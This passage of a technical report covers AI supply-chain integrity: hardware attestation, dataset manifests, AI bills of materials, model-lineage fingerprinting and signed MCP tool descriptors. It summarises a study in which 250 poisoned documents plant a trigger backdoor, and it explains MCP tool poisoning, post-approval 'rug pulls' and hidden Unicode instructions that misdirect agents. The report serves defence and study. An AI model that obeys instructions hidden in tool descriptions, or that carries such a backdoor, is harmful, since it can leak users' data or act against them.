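With a check after every 50 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model produces), 20 checks require 1,000 tokens of output. An attacker who replaced the entire model would fail the first check. The system also watches the model's memory and blocks the model if it finds any changes. It relies on the device's operating system to report those changes, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the operating system. The system is meant to stop resellers from running unauthorised models on a manufacturer's hardware.

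### Physical attacks on attestation keys

The disputes so far assume the hardware's signature is genuine. In 2025, researchers published two practical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, that extract secrets from TEEs by attaching a device to the server's memory. According to Imamura, the equipment for TEE.fail costs less than a thousand dollars, and the attack can recover the keys that sign attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that on Intel TDX the attack also obtains the complete key that certifies a machine's attestation keys.

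Someone with such a key can forge a report with any measurement, for software that never ran in a TEE, and an ordinary verifier would accept it. The inference statements and audit certificates described above would also become unreliable, because they depend on the same hardware signatures. Old reports become doubtful too, since a thief could backdate a forged one. A timestamp from an independent service or an entry in a transparency log, both of which Bicakci's design includes, would show that a report existed before the theft.

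The usual response has been to treat physical attacks as out of scope, as Xie and colleagues, SLSA's draft and Imamura's protocol analysis do. Chip makers have fixed parts of the problem. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* describes AMD's measures against attacks on memory as selective. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix, and considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

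The practical defence is to keep attackers away from the machine. Imamura recommends that a party with no reason to cheat host the TEE, and suggests cloud providers because they tightly control access to their data centres. If Alder ran the insurer's server in its own building, it would have physical access and a motive to hide a change of model. A careful verifier also needs evidence of where the machine is, because a key stolen from a server in someone's office could sign reports that appear to come from a cloud server. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) concerns this kind of assurance for confidential VMs.

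This defence gives up part of the purpose of attestation, because TEEs were meant to let users avoid trusting whoever runs the machine. Data-centre security also does not stop attacks that use only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrates one on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the root secret from which their attestation keys are derived. The insurer should therefore have a rule for which processor models and firmware versions it accepts, and be able to change it quickly.

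### Availability in commercial services

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed the documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's Vertex AI. As of September 2026, none of the four lets customers obtain hardware attestation for ordinary model calls. The underlying components exist. Google rents out confidential VMs and runs an attestation service, Amazon has isolated environments called Nitro Enclaves, and NVIDIA documents a confidential mode for its H100 and B200 GPUs. Ansari attributes the gap to the vendors' product decisions and thinks they could close it within two to three years.

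He is more pessimistic about giving every output a certificate that covers the input, the weights and the TEE, and puts this in a category that typically needs five to ten years of research. That may be too cautious, since Duddu and He's prototype already produces something close to this for small models. But nobody has shown it working at the scale of a large commercial service.

Some existing signatures resemble hardware attestation but provide much less evidence. Anthropic signs blocks of Claude's reasoning, and Google attaches comparable signatures to Gemini's. These let the company's own service check that a block is authentic when a customer sends it back, but the customer can't use them to determine which weights or settings produced it.

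Microsoft, which Ansari's review does not cover, seems to have gone further. Bicakci cites a 2024 Microsoft description of a confidential inference service on Azure that runs a language model in a confidential VM. According to that description, a publicly verifiable policy specifies the approved model, server software and system prompts. Anthropic published design principles for confidential inference in 2025.

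Xie and colleagues report that attested gateways between customers and model providers also exist. Their own router adds about six milliseconds per request. The customer's software checks the router's measurement before sending anything confidential, which protects messages from the router's operator. But the provider does not have to attest anything, so the customer still can't tell which model answered.

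The insurer is in a better position than most customers because it has Alder's weights. It can rent a confidential VM with a suitable GPU and run the weights on an open-source server that reports their digest. If it used a closed model through one of the four services Ansari reviewed, it would have to trust the provider about which weights had produced the answer its policyholder received.

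## Training data and parent models as recorded inputs

Hardware can provide evidence about a machine, but a model's behaviour also depends on its training data and parent model. Alder's record for run 4417 lists both, with a digest for each. Input integrity means that a process used the inputs listed in its record and that nobody altered them.

Suppose the record names a file of 40,000 claims conversations. If someone swaps the file after the platform hashes it and before training starts, input integrity fails, and a digest exposes the swap. If the job also reads a second file that nobody listed, the named input may be intact, but the record is incomplete. Catching this requires a platform that blocks access to anything not on the list. If the listed file contains a claims handler's bad advice about medicines, the record can be accurate and complete while the data is poor, and someone has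 to read the conversations to catch the bad advice.

Run 4417 failed the integrity test with no attacker involved. The engineer removed a damaged file partway through the run, but the record still listed the full dataset.

### Dataset manifests

The simplest dataset record is a single digest of an archive. Anyone who has the archive can verify it against the digest, but nobody can tell from the digest whether the archive contains a particular document. A dataset manifest lists a digest for every document, so an investigator can hash a suspect document and look it up. The manifest needs little storage, since SHA-256 digests for 260 million documents, at 32 bytes each, take up about 8 gigabytes.

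The manifest has to describe the data that the training program read. Before training, developers usually remove duplicates, strip out page layout and convert the text into tokens, and each step changes the bytes. An investigator who hashed the original web page would get a hash that didn't match the cleaned version's, and might wrongly conclude that the model wasn't trained on that page. Alder can avoid this by treating each cleaning step as a build, with one manifest as its input and another as its output, and by keeping a table that links each cleaned document to its source. The training program should also hash each file while reading it, for the same reason that a server should hash weights once they are in memory.

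Some large datasets are only lists of web addresses, and everyone who trains on them downloads the pages separately. A digest of the list shows that nobody has edited the list, but the pages can still change. Suppose a curator lists three pages in January, with digests for two of them, and Alder downloads all three in June:

```
Page                    Digest in the list    Digest of the download
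clinic leaflet          7be2c0...41aa         7be2c0...41aa
pharmacy advice page    c41d96...0be7         09fa3d...b652
patients' forum         none                  e3b81f...7c90
```

The leaflet is unchanged. The advice page has changed, perhaps because the pharmacy corrected a typo or because someone bought the lapsed domain and rewrote the dosages. There is nothing to compare for the forum. Rejecting every mismatch would be safe, but it would also discard many pages with trivial changes, such as a new date in the footer.

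If Alder keeps the changed page and records its new digest, the record of Alder's own run is accurate. But Alder has then trained on text that the curator never saw, and another company using the same list could get different data under the same dataset name. A training record should therefore contain digests of the downloaded files, and Alder should keep the files themselves.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common training dataset.

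### How few documents implant a backdoor

An attacker may need far less than that. Souly and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a hidden trigger in a language model. Earlier work assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, which would be an unrealistic amount of text for a large model.

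The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data and repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The attack succeeds if the model writes normally until it sees the trigger and then produces gibberish. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable:

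```
perplexity = exp( - average of log p(token) )
```

If every token in a text had a probability of 1 in 200, for example, the text would have a perplexity of 200. Text was already noticeably degraded when its perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The latter is well under a thousandth of the share of Dolma that Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker could reach.

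The pattern also held for other attacks. In one, the trigger made a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. In another, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. This experiment is closer to the situation of Alder, which fine-tunes on conversations that other people supply.

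The study's result undermines the idea that a large enough dataset makes a small amount of poison harmless, but it doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to plant the medicine backdoor in a finished product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean data slowly weakened the language-switching attack.

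### From a poisoned document to the affected models

If Alder had trained the 13-billion-parameter model on documents averaging 1,000 tokens and kept a perfect manifest, the manifest would have about 260 million entries. The 250 poisoned documents would be among them, each with a correct digest and nothing to distinguish it from the other entries. Input integrity would hold, because Alder would have trained on exactly the files it recorded, including the poisoned ones.

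The manifest becomes useful once someone discovers the poisoned documents. If a security team publishes the digests of all 250, every developer with a manifest can search it and list the models trained on those documents. A developer who recorded only a dataset name would have to guess which version it had used, or treat every model trained on that dataset as suspect.

An investigator who found one poisoned document could not use its digest to find the other 249, because the documents in the study contained different random text and would all have different digests. The investigator would need to search the stored data for the trigger phrase. A record of each document's source would also help, because one account or website may have supplied them all.

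A match shows that a model trained on a document, but not that the model has the backdoor. A model trained on 60 of the documents may well be unaffected, since 100 weren't enough in the study. That threshold might not apply to a different attack, however. Staff can still use the number of matches to decide which models to test first.

### AI bills of materials

Buyers are more likely to receive an AI bill of materials than a developer's full manifest, which few will see. CycloneDX and SPDX, the two main formats for software inventories, now have AI profiles with fields for models, datasets, frameworks and configurations. A producer can sign the bill and attach it to a model's digest as an attestation.

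The entries in one bill can rest on very different evidence. As *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* describes, a tool called kBs-aibom inspects AI services and marks each attribute as declared, inferred or unresolved, with a pointer to the evidence. Entries that software measured directly make up a further kind, observed entries:

| Kind of entry | Origin | Example | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
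| Declared | the producer wrote it | dataset name on Alder's model page | Alder is mistaken or lying |
| Inferred | a tool deduced it from other evidence | base model guessed from a configuration file | another model has the same configuration |
| Observed | software measured it while the process ran | digest of the weights that a server loaded | the measuring software is faulty or compromised |

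Observation is valuable because declarations tend to be incomplete. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends capturing components at runtime because a program may load system libraries that no package list includes. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 container images in which common inventory tools missed 22.7% of the packages that programs executed.

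Training data can be observed only during the training run. The insurer can measure the weights on its server at any time, but it can't measure the data Alder trained them on in March. Unless Alder's platform hashed that data during training, the dataset entry will always be a declaration or an inference. A research tool called AIBoMGen writes and signs the bill of materials during training and includes digests of the datasets.

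Even a bill made up of declarations can support an automatic rule. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) built a server cluster that refuses a model unless its signed bill declares a licence from an approved list. The cluster rejected a model with a valid signature from a trusted key because its bill declared GPL version 3, which wasn't on the list. He also tested the rules with one acceptable workload and six faulty ones, and the cluster refused each faulty one for the right reason. But the rule checks only the declaration, so the cluster would have accepted the model if the signer had wrongly written "MIT" in the licence field.

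### Completeness and accuracy of the bills

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, generated bills for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a tool from OWASP, a software-security organisation, which fills in a CycloneDX bill from a model's public page and scores it out of 100. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7. Some of the individual fields were:

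| Field | Share of bills that contain it |
|---|---|
| Download location | 99.99% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Hyperparameters | 25.40% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Information about training | 0% |

The score counts a field as present whatever it contains. Nearly every bill had a description, for example, but only 211 of the 97,940 had one that was more than placeholder text. The dataset figure is probably inflated for the same reason, since a name such as "web text" would count. The zero for training information may be partly due to the tool, because Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that its extraction rules affect which fields appear.

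A high score is also poor evidence of good provenance. Many of the 269 top-scoring models were quantized copies in the GGUF format, the kind that Liu and Tsai could not trace to a reproducible build. Developers named a dataset for 64.93% of models with a research paper reference and 35.35% of those without, so developers who link to a paper seem to document more.

The habit of leaving fields empty seems to be a bigger obstacle than the formats themselves. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) reports a trial at a large multinational software company, where the fields of one open specification covered everything on the developers' internal checklists and 60% of the fields in existing model cards, the pages that describe models.

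None of these studies checked whether the entries in AI bills are true. The closest evidence comes from ordinary software, where researchers can list a project's components by hand and compare that list with a tool's output. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) did this for four tools. GitHub's tool listed more components than Microsoft's in Python and Java projects, but Microsoft's was more accurate in both, so a longer bill isn't necessarily better. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that tools were moderately accurate at detecting Python packages and poor at identifying suppliers and licences. AI bills are unlikely to do better on datasets, because tools can detect a software package from its files, but a model's weights contain no list of its training data.

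### Government guidance on contents

In May 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries published guidance on AI bills of materials (G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, 2026). It groups the recommended contents into seven clusters, including models, datasets and infrastructure. For a model, it recommends recording a digest of the weights, the producer's name and the model's lineage, such as the predecessor it was fine-tuned from. For datasets, according to IT-Administrator's *G7 fordert mehr Einblick in KI-Systeme*, it recommends recording the data's origin, possible biases, and whether the data is personal, copyrighted or otherwise sensitive.

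The guidance is not mandatory. Allan Friedman, who led the work on software inventories at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) until July 2025, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*) that he liked much of it but that many clusters were hard to measure or even define consistently across organisations. His criticism seems fair for "possible biases", but much less so for a digest.

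In July 2026 CISA and its partners also updated their general guidance, *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). It applies to all software, including AI, and adds an author's signature, component digests and the generation context, which is the stage at which the bill was made. This context would help the insurer distinguish a bill that Alder's platform generated during training from one that a tool later assembled from a web page.

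Another useful change is that SBOM authors should now distinguish between information they lack and information they are withholding, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Updates SBOM Minimum Elements, Replacing 2021 NTIA Guidance*. If Alder marks a dataset as withheld, the insurer can ask for it under a confidentiality agreement, but an agreement won't help if Alder doesn't know what the dataset was. Help Net Security's *CISA sets a new SBOM baseline* (2026) notes that CISA considers full verification of a bill's accuracy outside the scope of its minimum elements.

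### Parent models and the chain of records

A parent model, the model a developer starts from, is an input just as a dataset is, and it probably influences the result more than Alder's 40,000 conversations do. Developers alter parent models by fine-tuning, quantization and merging, which combines the weights of two or more models. All of these produce new files with new digests, and comparing digests doesn't show how much has changed. If one weight is altered, the new digest looks as unrelated to the original as the digest of a model trained from scratch.

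The original signature therefore stops at the first alteration, and whoever makes the change has to extend the chain. Suppose the insurer runs a compressed version of Alder's model:

```
File                       Digest            Record signed by      Parent in record
base model                 71aa3c...08fe     base developer        none
claims-assistant           9c41e0...d27b     Alder                 71aa3c...08fe
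claims-assistant, 4-bit    b52f77...1e09     a quantizing firm     9c41e0...d27b
```

The engineer starts with the file on the server and follows the parent digests upwards, checking one signature at each step. Each record is evidence only for its own step, so Alder's signature doesn't show what the quantizing firm did. The chain is only as reliable as its least trustworthy signer. A merged model has at least two parents, so the engineer has to follow every branch.

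A model's record identifies its parents but not the models later built on it. If researchers find a backdoor in 71aa3c...08fe, they have to search all later records for that digest to find the models built on it, and the search will miss models without records. Descent also doesn't prove that a model still has the backdoor, since further training may have weakened it. Souly and colleagues describe earlier research on whether backdoors survive such training as inconclusive.

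### Comparing weights where the chain is missing

Many provenance chains have gaps, sometimes deliberate ones. Cisco notes that a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy. In April 2026, Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, free software that compares two models and estimates whether they share an origin. Its researchers cite Composer 2, a model from the coding company Cursor that was partly built on Kimi 2.5, as an example of how layered model lineages have become.

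The kit first compares the models' configurations, such as the number and size of their layers, without loading any weights. Cisco says that pairs with identical specifications can be classified as related at this stage. When the configurations are ambiguous, the kit goes on to compare the weights through five signals:

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | the geometric relations among the lists of numbers that represent tokens |
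| Embedding norm distribution | the sizes of those lists, which reflect how often words appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | small rescaling layers that stay stable during fine-tuning |
| Layer energy profile | how the overall magnitude of the weights varies through the network |
| Weight-value cosine | the weights themselves, in a sample of matching layers |

The last signal is the easiest to illustrate. The cosine of two lists of weights, a and b, is their products added up and divided by the lengths of both lists as vectors:

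```
cos(a, b) = (a · b) / ( |a| × |b| )

parent        ( 2.0,  -1.0,  3.0 )
fine-tuned    ( 2.1,  -0.9,  2.9 )     cosine with parent = 0.999
unrelated     ( 1.0,   2.0,  0.0 )     cosine with parent = 0
```

Two unrelated models with only three weights each could easily have a high cosine similarity by chance. If they each had a million independent weights scattered around zero, the cosine would typically be about 0.001, so a value near 1 is very hard to explain without shared training.

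The kit combines the signals into a score from 0 to 1 and treats 0.70 or more as evidence of a common origin. It ignores similarities between tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens, because independently trained models often use the same one. For example, StableLM and Pythia share a tokenizer, although neither descends from the other.

Cisco tested its open-source lineage toolkit on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* gives an accuracy of 96.4%, a precision of 98.1% and a recall of 94.6%. These figures imply one false match and three missed relationships. Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into a 4-layer one (training the smaller model to imitate the larger). The toolkit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized copy,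 including those released by a different organisation under a new name.

That false match matters more when the kit scans for a match than when it compares two models, because a scan checks one model against fingerprints of about 150 base models. If one unrelated pair in 56 also produced a false match in a scan, each scan would return two or three wrong candidates on average. The real rate is probably lower, because Cisco deliberately chose difficult pairs, but one error is too little data to estimate how much lower.

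An investigator should also check which evidence a result rests on. Cisco notes that models from Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral use the same building blocks, and that a configuration file can't show whether anyone copied the weights. A match from the first stage alone is therefore weak evidence. According to Cisco's *Model provenance detection and family identification toolkit*, users have to download the weight fingerprints separately, and without them a scan relies only on metadata and tokenizers, so its results are weak evidence too.

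### Common descent and the identity of the modifier

If the quantizing firm kept no record and the kit gives the insurer's file a score of 0.97 against Alder's model, the insurer has good evidence that the two are related, but not of which came first. Cosine similarity is the same in either order, so the score is consistent with the file being a copy of Alder's model, Alder's model being a copy of the file, or both having the same parent. Release dates may settle the order, but they are not part of the comparison.

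The weights also carry no signature. If someone had altered the model between Alder and the insurer, the score couldn't show whether the firm, one of its employees or an intruder had done it. A high score can't rule out a harmful change either. A short round of poisoned fine-tuning might add a backdoor while changing the weights very little, and the kit would still give the altered model a high score because it is good at recognising fine-tuned copies.

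Someone might hide a copied model by rearranging its weights without changing its behaviour. Cisco's list of test cases doesn't include deliberate disguise, so a low score is weaker evidence of independence when the developer has a reason to conceal the origin. The method also needs the weights of both models, so it can't be used on closed services.

The comparison is most useful to the insurer as a lead. It suggests asking Alder, which can supply its signed record and the full-precision weights. The insurer could then make and sign its own 4-bit copy from those weights, which would be easier than trying to reconstruct what the quantizing firm did.

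## Signed tool descriptors

Weights stay the same after the insurer downloads them, but a supplier can rewrite a tool's description between conversations. The next time the model runs, it reads the new text as guidance, even though nobody at the insurer has installed anything.

The usual format for these descriptions comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a study of more than 177,000 MCP tools, which found that the share able to change something in the outside world, rather than only look things up, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. A misleading description can therefore do more damage than it could in 2024.

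### The text a model reads

An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the user's machine or on the supplier's. The insurer's assistant contains a client, which asks each server for its list of tools and puts the descriptors into the model's context. Suppose a company called Birch Systems supplies the claims lookup. Its descriptor, in the form that Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) defines, might be:

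```
{
  "name": "lookup_claim",
  "description": "Get the status of a claim",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "claim_number": {
        "type": "string",
        "description": "Number on the claims letter"
      }
    },
    "required": ["claim_number"]
  }
}
```

A descriptor can also have a display title, icons, a schema for the tool's output and annotations about its behaviour. The format has no field for a signature, a digest or a version number.

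If Birch adds the sentence "Also use this tool for questions about medicines" to the description, the lookup code doesn't change and would still pass all its old tests. But the description influences when the model calls the tool and what it sends, so when a policyholder asks about a prescription, the model may now answer from a claims file instead of referring them to a doctor.

A descriptor can even affect another supplier's tools. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) explains that a model reads all the descriptions before it chooses a tool. A misleading description can therefore make the model give the wrong recipient to a good email tool, even if the model never calls the tool being described. Users may not notice, because all but one of the applications in the study showed only short summaries of tool calls by default.

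Model Context Protocol (2025) instructs developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The insurer must then work out which servers to trust, and why.

### Descriptor, software, service and account

Birch's signature on its descriptor would cover the text above and nothing else. It would be easy to read more into it, because a user who sees "signed by Birch Systems" next to a tool probably thinks of the whole tool. The evidence for each part is different:

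| Object | Possible evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptor | signature, stored digest | how a model will respond to the text |
| Server software | package digest, build provenance | whether the supplier's machine runs this software |
| Running service | website certificate, hardware attestation | with only a certificate, which software is answering |
| Publisher's account | proof of control over a name or domain | who is using the account, and their intentions |

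The usual evidence for a remote service is its certificate, which shows only that the client reached the domain in the address. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, points out that an attacker can get a valid certificate for their own domain. Hardware attestation could show which software is running, but only if Birch ran its server in a trusted execution environment and let customers check it.

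### What the official registry verifies

The MCP Registry is the standard's official catalogue of public servers and is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, it stores metadata such as a server's name, its location and instructions for starting it. The client gets the tool descriptors later, from the server itself, so Birch can change their wording without changing its registry entry.

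The registry checks that a publisher controls the name it publishes under. According to the Model Context Protocol authentication guide, Birch can log in through GitHub and use a name that begins with its GitHub account. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under the organisation's name. Birch can instead prove that it controls its web domain by placing a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signing with the matching private key.

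For most kinds of server software that users download, the registry also checks for the server's name inside the package. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* lists where the name goes in each of these formats, such as a particular field in npm packages and a label in container images. A stranger can't easily claim a Birch package in one of these formats, because they would have to edit the package to add their own server's name. The check is evidence of a link between a package and a registry name, but not of how anyone built the package.

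A flaw in this check became public in May 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026), versions of the registry before 1.7.9 skipped the label check whenever the service hosting a container image refused a request because of too much traffic. A publisher could then list an image that belonged to someone else. OSV rates the flaw as low severity.

The registry also handles digests unevenly. Packages in the MCPB format don't go through the name check. Their entries must contain a SHA-256 digest. Clients check this digest before installation, but the registry doesn't. A publisher can identify a container image by either a digest or a tag such as "1.0.0". The tag is weaker evidence because a publisher can usually move it to a different image later.

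Remote servers get the least checking. Model Context Protocol's *Remote Servers* states that the registry does not verify that a publisher controls the server's web address. Someone could list Birch's real server under an unrelated name, or list a server under a name from one domain when its address is on another. The page warns users not to infer ownership or endorsement from a shared address.

The registry leaves security scanning to package registries and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Its maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and completely broken servers, according to Model Context Protocol's *Moderation Policy*, which describes the registry as "quite permissive". Removals may take time to reach users because marketplaces are expected to fetch updates only about once an hour.

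### Instructions hidden in the first release

*MCPXKIT* (2025) credits Invariant Labs, a security company, with discovering tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains instructions meant to misdirect the model. Acharya and Gupta describe a demonstration in which a tool that offered a "Fact of the Day" could get an agent to leak the user's entire WhatsApp history. The tool looked harmless to the user, but the model also received the instructions.

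If Birch's first release contained an instruction like this, Birch could still sign it with a valid signature. The insurer would approve the descriptor and store its digest, and every later comparison would match. Of the six premises, binding and currency could hold while sufficiency failed from the first day. Pinning, which means accepting only the stored version, would help keep the malicious text in place.

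Someone therefore has to read the text before approving it, and what they see may be incomplete. *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026) discusses tool descriptions containing text that reaches the model but does not appear on the approval screen. According to the paper, signing schemes don't prevent this when the publisher is legitimately registered. The insurer's reviewers should work from the exact text the client sends to the model.

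Acharya and Gupta report results from MCPTox, a benchmark with 1,312 malicious test cases on 45 real MCP servers. The attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini. Acharya and Gupta attribute this to the model's skill at following instructions, which also makes it useful with tools. The model dates from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about how often the attacks would succeed against current models.

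Automatic scanners can help with the reading. Invariant Labs built one called MCP-Scan, and another system, MCP-Guard, combines pattern matching, a trained detector and a language model. Acharya and Gupta give MCP-Guard's accuracy as 89.63%. That sounds high, but most descriptors are presumably harmless. Suppose 10 descriptors out of 1,000 are malicious and the scanner is equally accurate on both kinds:

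```
malicious descriptors caught       0.8963 × 10     =  about 9
harmless descriptors flagged       0.1037 × 990    =  about 103
```

Reviewers would have to read about 112 flagged descriptors to find nine of the ten bad ones. That is much less work than reading all 1,000, so a scanner is useful as a first filter, but it would be a poor basis for automatic approval.

### A descriptor that changes after approval

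MCP allows a server's tool list to change. A server should notify clients that have asked for updates, but a dishonest server can withhold the notification. Under a July 2026 revision described in Model Context Protocol (2026), clients can also keep a copy of the list for a period the server sets, which is five minutes in the specification's example.

*MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP has no built-in way for a client to check whether a tool has changed since the user approved it. In its hypothetical example, a security team audits a server, then an attacker breaks in and adds instructions for stealing files to one tool's description. Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a "rug pull".

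Signing is an early answer to this problem. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommended in April 2025 that registries sign the descriptions they store. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, worked out a fuller scheme, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface:

1. The provider writes a definition with the tool's name, description, schemas, version number and required permissions, and signs all of it.
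2. The client obtains the provider's public key separately, for example from a trusted registry or with the application itself.
3. The client checks the signature before the user or the model sees the tool. If the check fails, the client can hide the tool, show a warning or block it.
4. The first time a tool appears, the client asks the user to approve it, then stores the version number and a hash of the definition.
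5. When the client receives the definition again, it compares both values with the stored ones. A newer version or a different hash leads to another request for approval. The operator decides what happens with an older version.

In another variant, an identity provider issues a signed token for each version of a tool. The token lists the tool's permissions, and the identity provider can revoke it if someone steals the tool provider's credentials.

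Suppose the insurer approved Birch's descriptor in March, and in June somebody with access to Birch's signing key adds the sentence about medicines but keeps the version number. An ETDI client would find this:

```
                 Stored in March     Received in June    Result
signature        valid               valid               accept
version          1.4                 1.4                 match
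digest           5d20b7...93ca       e8f14c...207d       mismatch
```

The signature check alone would have accepted the new text. It can catch a change by someone without the key, such as an intruder with access only to the server, but the client needs the stored digest to catch a change signed by Birch or a key thief. In Bhatt and colleagues' sample code, the client logs this mismatch as tampering but still lets the user approve the new text. A stricter client would refuse it, because two different texts under one version number mean something has gone wrong at the provider.

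The stored digest has to cover everything the model reads. A client that hashed only the main description would miss a malicious edit to the description of the claim number. Even digests of whole descriptors aren't quite enough, because a new tool from a different server can change how the model uses Birch's tool without changing the digest of Birch's tool. So the insurer should also store a digest of the complete set of tools it has approved.

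MCP recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order, which makes this easier. But a server may offer different tools to users with different permissions, so the insurer would need a separate approved list for each role. The client should also compare the digest of the copy it is about to give the model, for the same reason that a server should hash weights after loading them.

Comparing digests detects a change but doesn't show whether it is harmful. A corrected spelling mistake triggers the same alert as an added instruction to leak files. If suppliers edit their descriptions every week, users will probably start approving the changes without reading them. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that requests for new approval need careful design. However, they present ETDI as a proposal with demonstration code and don't measure how users respond.

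There is little test data on changed descriptors. Acharya and Gupta compared three MCP security benchmarks, and none fully covered changes after approval. The 72.8% figure comes from attacks with malicious descriptions, which signing does not prevent, so it can't be used to estimate how much a signing scheme would help.

### An honest descriptor and a dishonest service

Suppose Birch's descriptor never changes and the tool still returns the status of a claim, as described, but the server also starts sending a copy of every claim number to a stranger. The signature is still valid and the digest still matches, because neither covers the code that handles the request.

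ETDI could miss the rug pull that Bhatt and colleagues use as an example. In their invented scenario, a user approves a tool called "Daily Wallpaper". The provider later changes the code so that it also searches the user's documents for financial information, and keeps the old name and version number to avoid a new request for approval. If the provider also leaves the definition unchanged, ETDI's comparison will not detect the new behavior. ETDI requires a new version for any change in what the tool does, but a provider who intends to steal documents is unlikely to follow that rule.

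ETDI lets a provider include a hash of the tool's interface, the formal description of which requests it accepts and what it returns. Checking this hash would reveal a new function that a provider openly adds, but not the theft of claim numbers, since Birch's server would still accept the same requests and return the same answers.

The keyv compromise is a real case of this in ordinary software. The poisoned releases kept the same names and stated purpose, so a signature on a description of keyv would have stayed valid.

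The insurer's best defence is probably to run the server software itself, if Birch offers it as a package. It can then accept only a particular package digest, check the build provenance, and stop the program from contacting any address it doesn't need. With a remote service, the insurer can only limit what it sends, for instance by using claim numbers without names, and keep records of each call for a later investigation.

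Metere's system, mcp-attested, is built around such limits. The server publishes a small signed document at a fixed web address, with its identity and the most sensitive class of data it is cleared to handle. Before the agent calls any tool, the client checks that:

1. the signing key is on a list of trusted keys and has not expired;
2. the key's owner is allowed to vouch for the class of data that the document claims;
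3. the signature is valid;
4. the server is cleared for the data in question;
5. the server's address is one of those in the document, if the document lists any.

The client then applies a separate list of permitted tools. In Metere's example, the agent may search messages and write drafts through Google's Gmail server. If a malicious message causes the model to request a tool called "delete_everything", the client blocks the request before contacting Google, even if the server offers that tool. Google doesn't publish one of these signed documents, so the product relies on its own signed configuration here.

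Metere reports that the system refused every forged document and every disguised tool name in his tests, which used attacks written by a language model. He was testing his own company's product, and the tests covered whether a server and a tool get past the check. He acknowledges that the system doesn't stop an approved server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. The signed document also doesn't contain the tool descriptors. It can't yet be withdrawn, so a server that lost its approval could keep presenting the old document until the signing key expired or the insurer stopped trusting it.

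### Agent cards, MCPSHIELD and the state of adoption

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, which Google introduced, lets one agent find another and give it work. An agent describes itself in an agent card, much as a descriptor describes a tool. The publisher can sign the card with JSON Web Signature (JWS), a general standard for signing data. A client then obtains the publisher's public key, checks the signature, and rejects the card if anyone has altered it.

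Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, conclude that this gives A2A integrity and that the protocol leaves identity and authorisation decisions to other standards. The client therefore needs to get Birch's public key from somewhere other than the card. Otherwise, it would accept a false card that an attacker signed with a new key.

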